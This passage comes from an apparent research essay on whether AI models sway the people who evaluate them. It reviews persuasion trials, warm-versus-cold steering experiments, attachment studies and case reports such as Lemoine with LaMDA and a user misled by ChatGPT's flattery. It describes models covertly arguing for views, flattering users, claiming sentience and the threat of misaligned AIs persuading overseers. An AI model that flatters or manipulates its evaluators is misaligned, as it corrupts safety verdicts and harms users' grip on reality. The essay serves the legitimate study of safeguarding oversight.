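The rarity of the arguments explains only part of the gap between 0.034 and 0.36. When Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who received at least one covert argument because of the instruction, they got 0.068, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their views moved no further. The remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Passing remarks seem to have little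 effect on people's views, even when they recur. The trial did not test the effect of many long arguments on the same question, which an evaluator may receive.

All the groups in this trial had about the same contact time, but one conversation changed people's beliefs far more than eight weeks of chat about other things. A log of when and for how long an evaluator discussed the model's safety with it would therefore be more useful than a log of total contact time.

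Compared with participants who used an unmodified chatbot, those who used a modified one rated it as slightly more biased and slightly more intent on persuading them. They were also less willing to keep using it, but they trusted it about as much. An evaluator might similarly sense that a model is pushing a view and still rely on it, especially because her job does not let her switch to another model.

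A smaller experiment within the trial gives some idea of how quickly influence fades. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and told some of the chatbots to present it favorably. Those chatbots shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of the shift (0.101) remained three weeks later. If an evaluator's beliefs faded at a similar rate, a three-week break before her verdict would remove less than half of the model's influence. This estimate is rough because both figures have wide margins of error and social media is a very different subject from a model's safety.

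### Four conversations, a week apart

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated arguments about the same subject. In the study, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with a model. Each participant kept the same model and topic throughout: climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. They began each session by setting out their position in at least 50 words. The model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in that position and not to let the participant change the subject. The interface encouraged participants to argue too, with ready-made openings for asking whether the model was sure or telling it that it was wrong. This makes the conversations more like a red-teamer's than most in this research.

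In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), participants rated after each session how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. Their convictions mostly changed little, and people who began highly convinced rarely became much less so. Their reports of changed opinions varied more. Evidently, people can feel that a conversation has influenced them and still be just as sure of their original arguments. A company that only asked its evaluators whether a model had changed their minds could therefore get a misleading answer.

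The evidence for resistance is weaker than the number of conversations suggests. Carrillo and colleagues describe no comparison group that talked about something else, so they cannot separate the model's influence from the effect of thinking about a topic four times. All the outcomes are self-reported. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 770 completed everything and passed the quality checks. If people dropped out because they disliked being contradicted or lost interest, those who stayed may have reacted differently from those who left.

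Still, both longer trials bear on which pattern of risk in the rotation table applies to changes of belief. A single conversation with a good persuader can move opinions by 13 points in 15 minutes, and neither trial found clear growth over the following weeks. This looks more like the early risk that makes rotation backfire than the rising risk that makes it work. The conclusion is tentative because one trial delivered very few arguments and the other lacked a comparison group, and it doesn't cover attachment.

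### What makes a conversation persuasive

If a company knew which part of a conversation persuades people, it could remove that part and let the testing continue. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) looked for that part by comparing different versions of a conversation. Each of the 2,193 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it. A model then tried to talk them out of it. In the standard version, average confidence fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, from 80.5 to 69.6.

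The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Confidence fell by about as much when they presented the exchange as a debate or told the model to inform rather than persuade. Telling participants beforehand that the model would try to change their minds did not clearly weaken the effect. The effect weakened substantially only when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, in which case confidence fell by 3.8 points. Each comparison could reliably detect only large differences, of about six or seven points, so some of the other features may have small effects.

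In the conspiracy study, halving the length of the model's replies did not clearly reduce the effect, whereas the tighter limit used by Hackenburg and colleagues did. The number of factual claims may explain the difference. The halved replies still contained two thirds as many claims as the originals, while the tighter limit removed about two thirds of them. A mild limit on length may therefore protect an evaluator very little.

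Evidence accounts for most of the persuasion, which is encouraging in one way. People with mistaken beliefs changed them when they got relevant facts, and an evaluator who does the same is learning. But participants in the policy experiments responded to false claims as readily as to true ones. A fluent series of specific claims about how a model was trained, or why a safeguard cannot fail, might therefore persuade an evaluator whether or not the claims are true.

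A single written message can have most of the effect of a live conversation. In a second experiment, Costello and colleagues replaced the dialogue with one message tailored to the participant, and it kept an estimated 79% of the effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the researchers who ran the policy experiments, reports a similar comparison. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with one model and 52% more with another, so the message alone achieved about two thirds to 70% of the effect. A fresh reviewer who reads a model's written defense of its own conduct could therefore be influenced almost as much as if she had talked to it. Removing the model's arguments from the file protects her much more than keeping her from talking to the model.

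Some of the influence may come from how people behave toward a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking with another participant and others with a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against their initial view. Those who believed it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people said that an AI cannot really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed, so they presumably saw little point in trying to change it.

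Evaluators always know that they are talking with a machine. A red-teamer attacking a model is unlikely to stop arguing with it, since arguing is her job. Her risk of being persuaded is probably greater when she asks the model to explain an odd result and gets a plausible answer. She may see no reason to dispute it, particularly if she has another 40 results to review.

Challenging a model within the conversation may not be enough to check its output. An MIT Sloan article describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants tried to check a model's suggestions for a business case. Its replies defended its original answer more strongly as the consultants challenged it harder. The article recommends checking a model's output outside the chat. For an evaluator, that would mean running another test instead of asking the model whether it is sure.

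Trust in AI also affects how much people change their beliefs, though less than the title of the Talk2AI analysis suggests. Carrillo and colleagues found that trust in language models was the strongest predictor of how much people said their opinions had changed. Costello and colleagues, who used control groups, pooled three experiments and found that each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale added about two points to the drop in people's confidence in their conspiracy theory. But even among people with low trust in AI, confidence fell 10.7 points more than in the control group. By that measure, a company that hired only evaluators who were skeptical of AI would reduce a model's influence on them but not eliminate it.

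### The dispute over effects outside the laboratory

Researchers generally agree that models persuade people in experiments, but disagree over how much this matters when people aren't being paid to listen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models. If the models were as persuasive in ordinary life as in studies, he argues, the results should be visible, but he finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that the difficulty is getting someone's attention in the first place. Velez and colleagues similarly conclude from their own trial that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because persuasive conversations are rare in everyday use.

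There is some evidence on the other side. In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus, which they could keep or donate to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a model raised it by 21.3 pence. An earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found sizable effects on political behavior, including signing real petitions. Participants took real actions in these experiments, but researchers had arranged the conversations that led to them, so the results don't address the point about attention.

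Another objection is that studies of set-piece arguments test the wrong kind of influence. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a future in which people never think to check a falsehood because it comes in the same helpful, authoritative form as everything else the AI tells them, with apparently independent sources to support it. The covert chatbot in the voter trial was a mild version of this and had little effect, but it was promoting one policy through occasional remarks, not supplying most of what its users knew about the subject. An evaluator who relies on a model to summarize its own transcripts is more exposed to this kind of influence than those voters were.

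Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks that it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current models are, and that people understand this ability much less well than AI's skill at mathematics or hacking. He counts building relationships, capturing attention and deception as forms of persuasion, but most of the experiments test only whether a short dialogue changes an opinion.

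Skeptics explain the gap mainly by saying that people outside the laboratory rarely give a chatbot sustained attention on the subject it is arguing about. This explanation applies less to overseers, because AI companies pay evaluators to give that attention. In this respect their work is much closer to the laboratory experiments than to ordinary life, so the larger figures are the safer guide to what one long argument could do.

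Velez and colleagues observe that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, where outside auditors could find it. The company also has a protection that a democracy lacks, because it can keep every conversation between its evaluators and a model. It could have someone search the model's messages for arguments about the model's own safety, the test or the evaluator's judgment.

### From the public to evaluators

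In most of these trials, the researchers told the model to persuade, but a company usually tests models without that instruction. The best evidence on how models affect opinions without it comes from *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with 616 people in the main comparison. Opinions shifted even when the model was not told to persuade, and the direction and size of the shift depended on the model's stance. Opinions were highly stable in a control group that did not talk with a model. The effect on someone judging the safety of a model that was not told to persuade could be much smaller or larger.

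Nearly all the participants were members of the public, many of them regulars on paid survey sites, and the topics were mostly political. These participants had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas an evaluator puts her name to a report and can expect colleagues to question it. Her knowledge of the subject may also make her slightly harder to persuade. In the policy experiments, the models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

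Other differences could make evaluators more vulnerable. A voter who hears a doubtful claim about basic income can consult independent sources, whereas much of an evaluator's information comes from the model. The persuaders in the policy experiments were also strangers to participants, while an evaluator has worked with her model for months. Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing relationships can make text messages unusually effective. They also tested models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, that are older than the ones evaluators now have to judge.

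A model may also change people's beliefs without changing their actions, or the reverse. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's effects on attitudes and behavior can be uncorrelated, and that information-dense conversations do less to produce real political action. An evaluator might become more confident in a model but still recommend delaying it because the written criteria require that, or she might keep her doubts and sign off anyway.

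None of the trials had trained evaluators judge the model they were talking with. The policy experiments measured how far opinions moved, but policy questions have no agreed right answers, so researchers could not count errors. In the conspiracy study, people's beliefs moved toward the truth. A 13-point shift in an evaluator's confidence could correct a mistake or cause one. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to ask evaluators to judge models with known faults, let some evaluators talk with the model and give the others only its records, then count the wrong verdicts in each group.

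## Experiments on attachment and reliance over weeks of use

The persuasion experiments tracked opinions, but an evaluator can grow fond of a model without changing her opinion of it. Attachment also seemed the influence most likely to grow with accumulated hours of use, and rotation is worthwhile when an influence grows this way. To test whether attachment does, researchers need people to return to the same model for weeks and report how they feel about it.

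### A month with a warm or a cold model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues paid 2,028 British adults to talk with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant one of five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, described experiences of their own and gradually confided in the user. Half of the participants discussed personal and emotional matters, and half debated UK policy. For half of all participants, the model could draw on notes of their earlier conversations.

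The researchers made the versions with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the numbers a language model uses internally to represent text. They derived the vector from about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold one to the same message. Adding the vector at one stage of processing makes warm replies more likely, subtracting it makes cold replies more likely, and using half of it gives a milder version. The underlying model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, was the same for everyone, and steering hardly changed its scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. The steered model also kept its manner when a simulated user asked for a different one, whereas models given written instructions often changed theirs.

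The model's score on a test of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% between the coldest and warmest settings the researchers tried. The trial used a slightly narrower range of settings, but it still cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of agreeing with the user.

In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the warm models fell and ratings of the cold ones rose. Attachment, however, grew over the weeks. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, and those with warm models were 6.0 points sadder on average. Sadness rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones, even as people felt less and less understood by the model.

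The warmth of the model and the subject of the conversations had different effects. The table gives average differences in points out of 100.

| What participants rated | Warm models compared with cold | Personal subjects compared with policy |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
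| Relying on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| How conscious AI assistants seem | +11.0 | +5.4 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Warmth mainly changed how people saw the model, while personal subjects mainly changed how much they relied on it. The researchers defined reliance as wanting to consult the model between sessions and using its information or advice. The gap in reliance between personal and policy conversations grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

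Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm version and weaker with the warmest one, which may have been warmer than people accept from a machine. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models tended to be warmer. The typical 2025 model fell between the unmodified and moderately warm versions, slightly closer to the latter. Unless that trend has reversed, evaluators are probably working with models close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment, a risk that managers would miss if they worried only about extremely warm models.

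### What repetition added

A limit on contact makes sense only if repeated contact has a greater effect than a single session. For comparison, Kirk and colleagues gave another 1,506 people one session and questioned them again about five weeks later. At the end of the last session in each study, participants learned that the servers would shut down. They could say goodbye to the model or finish at once. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money.

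After a month of conversations, 44% of participants said goodbye to the model. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-session group said goodbye. Ordinary politeness may therefore explain much of the 44%. People also said goodbye unusually often to the coldest version, and 16% of those who did felt worse about the model afterwards, so a goodbye is not purely a sign of affection. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to one session or twenty, and people willing to sign up for a month of conversations may differ from people willing to have one.

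The weekly rise in sadness is ambiguous too. Most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. Their attachment may have been growing all along, or the approaching end may have made them notice a bond that had formed much earlier. In the second case, an evaluator might feel nothing unusual until her own verdict could take the model away. Participants apparently settled on seeing the model as a friend or a tool within the first week, which also suggests that some of the change comes early. The trial therefore gives only modest support to the idea that attachment keeps deepening with contact.

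The trial's clearest example of undue influence is in participants' beliefs about AI consciousness. After a month, participants with warm models answered 4.9 points higher than those with cold models when asked whether AI assistants really are conscious, feel emotions and are aware of themselves, though most participants still doubted it. The questions were about AI assistants in general, but the researchers had produced the difference by adjusting one model's manner, which is not good evidence about whether AI systems are conscious.

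In the single-session group, the corresponding difference was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Kirk and colleagues infer that people have to interact repeatedly before they extend their impression of one model to AI in general. But they questioned the single-session group a month after its only conversation and the other group right after its last one, so an effect that appeared after one conversation and faded within a month would have given the same result.

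A shift of 5 points is small, but such beliefs could influence an evaluator who has to decide whether to recommend retraining or withdrawing a model. If she has come to suspect that the model can suffer, she has a reason to hesitate that is unrelated to its safety.

### Heavy use and dependence

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran another four-week trial in 2025, with 981 people who talked with ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to type or speak, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness or emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked longer to begin with.

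An employer sets most of an evaluator's hours with the model. If loneliness explains much of the link between use and dependence, the link overstates the effect of 600 assigned hours on her. It may apply better to the hours she chooses to add at home.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) draws a more worrying conclusion from the same trial, arguing that emotional support from AI is path-dependent, meaning that people who receive it become more inclined to seek it again. Preferences changed substantially among participants who had personal or open-ended conversations, even though nobody had told the chatbot to provide emotional support. This matters for evaluators because they mostly work with general-purpose models. However, everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not compare them with people who used no chatbot.

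*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that made this kind of comparison. It randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against treating AI companions as inherently addictive, but it is weaker evidence about attachment, since people can play a word game every day without caring about it.

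The evidence over longer periods is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for conversations with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. But 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots, so the bond does not always deepen with time. The other 743 people did not return for the second survey, and they may have been the least attached or the worst off.

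Time spent may also be a poor measure of how dependent people feel. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' own accounts of their dependence on AI did not match measures based on time. A company that relied on hours alone could overlook an evaluator who consults a model briefly but feels unable to decide anything without it.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to spend either a few hours or many hours with the same model, which is the comparison a limit on hours depends on. Kirk and colleagues randomized the model's warmth and the subject of conversation but not the number of sessions, and the MIT and OpenAI researchers let participants choose how much to talk. The word-game trial randomized whether participants used a chatbot, but everyone in the chatbot group followed the same daily schedule.

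### Whether the bond counts as attachment

Psychologists disagree about whether people's bonds with chatbots count as attachment. In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them for comfort in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that applied this standard to 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, concluded that people can form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies did not show true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

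The reviewers had lost the detailed records of their original search and did not claim to have found every relevant study. They also included robots and scripted chatbots, which create different conditions from a long conversation with a modern model. But other reviewers share their doubts about the evidence. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) examined 22 empirical papers on reliance, companionship and dependence, and rated the evidence as lower-leverage in 16 and only moderate in the other six. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of what happens when people lose an AI companion, finds that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on one as a clinical disorder.

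Kirk and colleagues placed 23% of the participants in their trial in a "dependency" pattern because, over the month, these people liked the model less but felt sadder when conversations ended. The classification used only the direction of each change, so small changes could be enough, and such a clinical-sounding label can easily overstate the finding. About one more person fell into this group for every 23 who had a warm model instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who discussed personal subjects with a warm model instead of debating policy with a cold one.

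However, a clinical threshold is wrong for overseers. A judge should not try a close friend, even if the friendship is not an addiction. An evaluator's bond with a model matters if her reluctance to lose the model would change her recommendation, which could happen even if the bond doesn't serve all four functions in attachment theory.

Some people mind losing even a general-purpose chatbot. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 54,861 posts on Reddit forums for two products, written in the 30 days before and after major updates. On the forum for Replika, a companion app, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after the company removed erotic role-play in 2023. On the ChatGPT forum, it rose from 20% to 33% after OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder, in 2025. Posts expressing sadness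 and anger about a loss also became more common, and users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else.

People who post on such forums are more likely than most to be heavy users, so a company can't use these figures to estimate how many of its evaluators would react this way. But evaluators go through such changes often, because they work with successive versions of a model. An evaluator who becomes attached to one version might judge it too leniently, then miss its manner and judge the next version too harshly.

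### From attachment to a lenient verdict

No trial has measured whether attached users judge a model's safety more leniently. The closest evidence, from the trial by Kirk and colleagues, is reassuring. Participants liked the warm models more than the cold ones but, on average, rated them no more helpful, and this did not change over the month. However, those ratings had no consequences for the model. An unfavorable safety verdict might lead the company to withdraw it, and the prospect of losing the model could make an attached evaluator reluctant to give one.

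Kirk and colleagues also collected data on influence. Every week, participants talked with the model about moral dilemmas and about whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers kept the results for a separate paper. Those results could show whether a month of talking with a warm model makes people easier to persuade, but an attached evaluator may be lenient even if the model never argues for anything.

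The steering vector would allow a more direct test. Researchers could give people a warm or cold version of the model for a month, then show everyone the same written record of the model's failures and ask how serious each failure is and whether the company should withdraw the model. Because both groups would read the same record, differences in the record could not explain milder ratings from the warm group. The researchers would also have to ensure that both groups saw equally good conduct during the month, because people who have watched a model behave well may have good reason to forgive a failure.

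Until somebody runs such a test, estimates for evaluators have to allow for how little contact the participants had. Twenty sessions of five to ten minutes total between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes, which a full-time red-teamer could exceed in a day. If attachment depends on hours, a red-teamer could become much more attached than the participants did. But a month in the trial is a better guide to a month of red-teaming than the hours suggest if attachment depends on returning to the same model week after week. Which of these is true would affect whether a company should set its limit in hours or in weeks.

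An evaluator's conversations usually resemble the policy debates more than the personal conversations, so evaluators probably rely on the model less and confide in it less. But a red-teamer who tests how a model treats distressed users may draw on her own troubles to make the role convincing, and someone who debugs code with the model all afternoon may come to rely on it without confiding anything.

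Starting each test in a new conversation may not prevent evaluators from becoming attached to a model. In the trial, whether a model remembered earlier conversations mostly made no detectable difference to attachment. Even when the model had no memory, participants with a warm version thought it was more tailored to them than participants with a cold version did.

A cooler manner looks more promising. Participants came to like the cold models more as the weeks passed and found them just as helpful as the warm ones. A company could therefore give evaluators a cooler version for routine work such as writing test scripts. For the tests, evaluators would still need the version the public will use, because they have to judge its warmth and its tendency to flatter, among other things.

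## Case reports of evaluators and heavy users

Participants in the trial of warm and cold models used them for a few hours over a month. Outside the laboratory, some people have spent hundreds of hours with a chatbot in less than a month, and a few came away with beliefs that almost nobody around them shared. Researchers could hardly reproduce such episodes ethically, so the evidence comes from case reports of individuals, including a man who was testing a model for his employer. These reports usually exist because something went wrong.

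### The tester who concluded that LaMDA was sentient

Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organization, had been at the company for about seven years. In the fall of 2021 he began testing LaMDA, an unreleased system for building chatbots. According to *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), his task was to find out whether LaMDA used discriminatory or hateful speech. When he asked it about religion, he noticed it talking about its rights and personhood. In NPR's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022), he recalls having further conversations with it "just for my own personal edification".

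One exchange with LaMDA changed Lemoine's mind about Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which tells robots to protect themselves unless this conflicts with human orders or safety. He had objected that the law seemed to make robots slaves. LaMDA asked whether a butler was a slave. When Lemoine answered that butlers get paid, LaMDA replied that it needed no money because it was an AI. He took this reply as a sign of self-awareness. He told Tiku that he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried experiments to prove it.

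In late March 2022, Lemoine and a colleague held nine conversations with LaMDA and edited them into one interview, which he shared with top executives in April. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into his claim that LaMDA was sentient and rejected it. Lemoine invited a lawyer to talk with LaMDA and told a representative of a congressional committee about what he considered Google's unethical conduct. On June 6, Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality. Before losing access, he wrote to a mailing list of 200 colleagues that LaMDA was sentient and asked them to take good care of it. Nobody replied, and he went public that week.

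Google dismissed Blake Lemoine in July 2022. It told CNN (2022) that he had persistently violated employment and data security policies, and it called his claims "wholly unfounded". Google also said that LaMDA had been through 11 separate reviews (Engadget, *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*).

Much of this looks like undue influence. Lemoine had become attached to LaMDA and wrote on his blog that he missed it. His main evidence was LaMDA's description of itself, which he had obtained with leading questions. In the interview, published as *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. He later told it that the purpose of the conversation was to convince more engineers that it was a person.

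When Tiku visited Lemoine and asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it thought she wanted a robot. But if LaMDA fits its answers to what the user seems to want, its claims to Lemoine that it was a person are no better as evidence than this denial.

His belief also changed how he tested. In TechTarget's *Ex-Google engineer Blake Lemoine discusses sentient AI*, he explains that he began asking for LaMDA's consent before every experiment. Its replies always gave consent, though hesitantly when he proposed testing whether emotional manipulation could make it break its rules. He ran that test and reports that the manipulation worked, so he was still finding faults, but he might have skipped the test if LaMDA had refused.

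The case is also consistent with sincere disagreement. Scientists have no agreed test for sentience, and Lemoine called his conclusion a working hypothesis. He marked where he had edited his own questions, supplied the raw transcripts and gave colleagues permission to check the logs. By his account, he asked Gennai what evidence would convince her, and she replied that nothing would, because programs can't be sentient. If that is accurate, better evidence could not have settled the dispute. Lemoine said he knows a person when he talks to one, and that standard could have led him to the same conclusion even if his judgment was sound. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, describes AI researchers as close to unanimous that he was wrong, but their disagreement doesn't show that LaMDA had impaired his judgment.

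Other people's reactions help a little. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, read a shortened version of the interview and saw a computer program, not a person. She had warned about such illusions before, so she wasn't neutral. Agüera y Arcas had talked with LaMDA himself and wrote that he increasingly felt he was "talking to something intelligent", but he rejected Lemoine's claim. An overseer can evidently have a strong impression of a mind without basing their judgment on it.

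Losing access to LaMDA did not change Lemoine's opinion. He still thought some AI systems were sentient when Futurism interviewed him ten months later, in April 2023. Rotating him earlier might have prevented the belief, but rotating him after it formed would only have kept him from acting on it as a tester. It is also unclear whether Google would have lost anything by keeping his results. Google had asked him about bias, and neither Tiku nor NPR reports any error in his answer.

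### False beliefs in long conversations

Several cases from 2025 involve beliefs that were plainly false. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. Fortune (2025) reports that his conversation with ChatGPT took 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. It lasted 21 days according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, and 19 according to Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*. Either figure implies at least 14 hours a day. A red-teamer on a full-time contract takes about two months to accumulate 300 hours.

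ChatGPT began to influence him long before he reached that total. Thirty-six messages after his first question about pi, it was comparing his remarks to the ideas of the most advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy. Within 48 hours he was obsessed. Even a 100-hour limit, which would be very strict for an evaluator, would have come too late for him.

Brooks had doubts throughout and tried to check. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he sounded crazy, and it said no. He sent screenshots to four friends, who were enthusiastic. He asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, which replied that if the theory were viable, he would be an almost unprecedented genius. When his brother told him to snap out of it, Brooks started playing it down around him.

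On May 24, after dozens of researchers had ignored his messages, he opened a new chat with Gemini and asked a more neutral question: if someone had created such a framework, what were the odds that it was wrong? Gemini put the chance of a real discovery close to zero. For half an hour he passed each chatbot's messages to the other, until he was sure that ChatGPT had misled him.

The same product first encouraged Brooks and then corrected him, and he attributed the difference to his leading questions. A person's second opinion on a model is similarly weak if the evaluator frames the question. Brooks had this problem with his friends, who saw only the screenshots he chose to send and knew no more mathematics than he did.

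Joe Alary, also from the Toronto area, spent five months building an AI companion that he believed was leading him to a grand theory of physics. He lost 60 pounds and spent more than $25,000 on equipment. His therapist called the police, and he went into a psychiatric ward, but he refused the medication after the chatbot supported his doubts about it. He stopped believing in the theory when programmers he had hired looked at his files and found that he had been overwriting the same file day after day, leaving only meaningless fragments of code.

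Examining the work persuaded Brooks and Alary when comments about their state of mind had not. Brooks could dismiss his brother's worry as a failure to understand, but not a specific objection to his method. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and a third man in Milton's article, Tom Millar, gave up his theory only after his wife left him. Still, the first two cases are some reason to have a colleague repeat an evaluator's tests rather than ask her whether she feels all right.

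Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran the company's own safety tools on one of Brooks's conversations, which had more than 200 messages. The tools flagged 86% of ChatGPT's messages for unwavering agreement and 91% for flattering Brooks as unique. An AI company could run similar tools on its evaluators' conversations and ask for a second opinion when the scores are high, without deciding whether the evaluator has changed.

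*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the largest collection of such conversations. It covers the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group that Brooks helps run. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 20,600 messages per person. The researchers defined 28 features, such as delusional thinking by the user, and used a language model to check every message for them. Its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time in a test sample, so percentages based on them are approximate.

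By this count, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of its messages, and presented itself as sentient in 21.2%. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, and they also ran longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Moore and colleagues point out that such messages could prolong a conversation or could be more likely when a user is already absorbed in it.

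Some users devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next, and many feared that its developer would erase it. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, so people can evidently keep up a bond across many short sessions.

About four fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o, which had a reputation for flattery, and OpenAI designed its successor to flatter less. But red-teamers often work with unfinished versions, or with versions whose safety measures the developer has removed, so they may not benefit from improvements in the released product.

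A user can be affected without long exposure to a persuasive system. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, later warned that "extremely short exposures" to it could induce delusional thinking in "quite normal people", according to McGill University.

### How common such episodes are

Case reports can show that something is possible but not how often it happens, because nobody counts the people who talked as long and were fine. Moore and colleagues even excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Google gave a rough count for LaMDA, saying hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with it and no one else had claimed it was alive. That suggests Lemoine's reaction was rare, but Google did not say how long the others had spent with it. Lemoine also told TechTarget that he wasn't the only Google scientist investigating LaMDA's sentience, and that his collaborator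 saw more going on inside some older models than he did.

Developers can better estimate how common such cases are because they hold all their users' conversations. NPR (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT. It also leaves out milder changes that could make a safety verdict unreliable, such as an evaluator becoming somewhat too forgiving of a model's failures.

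Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for less extreme effects in *Who's in Charge?*. They used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. The models rated it severe in 0.076% of conversations, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion. In 0.048%, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. The researchers treat this figure as a lower bound because people often don't return to report what happened next.

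According to a summary on The Biggish, about 1 in 1,200 of the study's conversations showed attachment to the AI, and 1 in 2,500 showed dependence on it for daily tasks. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when the user was attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a company should watch for evaluators who defer to a model as well as those who are fond of it.

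The risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with about 5% on society and culture and under 1% on software development. An evaluator's work is mostly technical, which is reassuring, but the conversations can move to other subjects, as Lemoine's did when they went from bias to religion and then to LaMDA's fears and feelings.

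Users gave favorable ratings more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential to lead them astray than to conversations in general. This fits the claim that people usually can't tell when a model is leading them astray, since many apparently enjoy it. Some noticed afterwards and expressed regret over sending messages that Claude had written for them.

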